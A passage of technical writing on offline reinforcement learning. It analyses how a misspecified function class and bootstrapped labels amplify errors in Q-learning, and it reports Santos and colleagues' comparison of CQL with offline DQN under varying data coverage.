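Santos and colleagues constructed a small problem in which the data distribution determines whether a misspecified class leads to good decisions. In state s₁, action a₁ gives a reward of 100, then leads to s₂ with probability 0.01 and otherwise ends the episode. Action a₂ gives −10 and always leads to s₂. In s₂, a₁ gives −35 and a₂ gives 30. The best policy takes a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₂, for an average return of 100.3.

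The linear class forces the value of a₁ in s₂ to be a fixed multiple of its value in s₁, such as 1.25, although the true values are −35 and 100.3. Q-learning with this class finds the optimal policy only if (s₁, a₁) and (s₂, a₁) are about equally common in the data. If (s₁, a₁) makes up more than about 65% of the records for these two pairs, Q-learning chooses the wrong action in both states.

At 70%, ordinary regression on the true Q* makes a mistake only in s₂, which the resulting policy rarely reaches, so it loses 0.65. Q-learning at the same percentage loses 145.3 because it transfers the overestimate for a₁ in s₂ back to a₂ in s₁ and therefore chooses a₂ at the start. This loss comes from combining a misspecified class with labels that depend on earlier estimates, not from missing state-action pairs, since the data contain all the relevant actions.

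Santos and colleagues also compared CQL with an offline version of DQN in six environments: two grids, a task with several parallel paths, and the pendulum, mountain car and cartpole control tasks. They generated data with policies ranging from optimal to deliberately bad. They either left the datasets unchanged or ensured that every state-action pair appeared at least once, dividing continuous states into bins to do so. The datasets contained between 50,000 and one million transitions. For each setting, they trained four times and evaluated each result over five episodes.

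DQN often failed on near-optimal data with little variety but improved substantially when the data contained every state-action pair. CQL learned well from the narrow datasets and gained little from the additional pairs. With every pair present, DQN outperformed CQL, especially when the data came from policies far from optimal. This fits the idea that pessimism protects against untested value estimates but can also discourage good actions that appear rarely in the data.

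Full coverage was not always necessary. In mountain car, DQN achieved a normalised reward of 0.97 with data that covered 68% of state-action pairs, compared with 0.94 with uniform data that covered every pair. But poor data could make its estimates diverge. In one grid, the average error in the Q-values reached 245,000 for some datasets, although no true value exceeded 10.

Performance also fell when the data came from policies far from optimal, even if the data included every state-action pair. Santos and colleagues suggest that a bounded concentrability coefficient may therefore not be enough. But a bounded coefficient can still be very large. If a pair has one record out of 50,000 and the optimal policy spends a tenth of its discounted time there, the ratio is 5,000. With uniform data over the grid's 320 pairs, the ratio would be 32.

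These six comparisons provide little evidence about misspecification amplification, because the neural networks could represent Q* and the transitions were almost deterministic. Measuring the effect of √C would require varying the coverage while holding the approximation error fixed. Even then, no number of small losses could show that a proposed worst-case constant is large enough, because the theorem covers every decision process and function class that meets its conditions, though a single large loss could show that the constant is too small.
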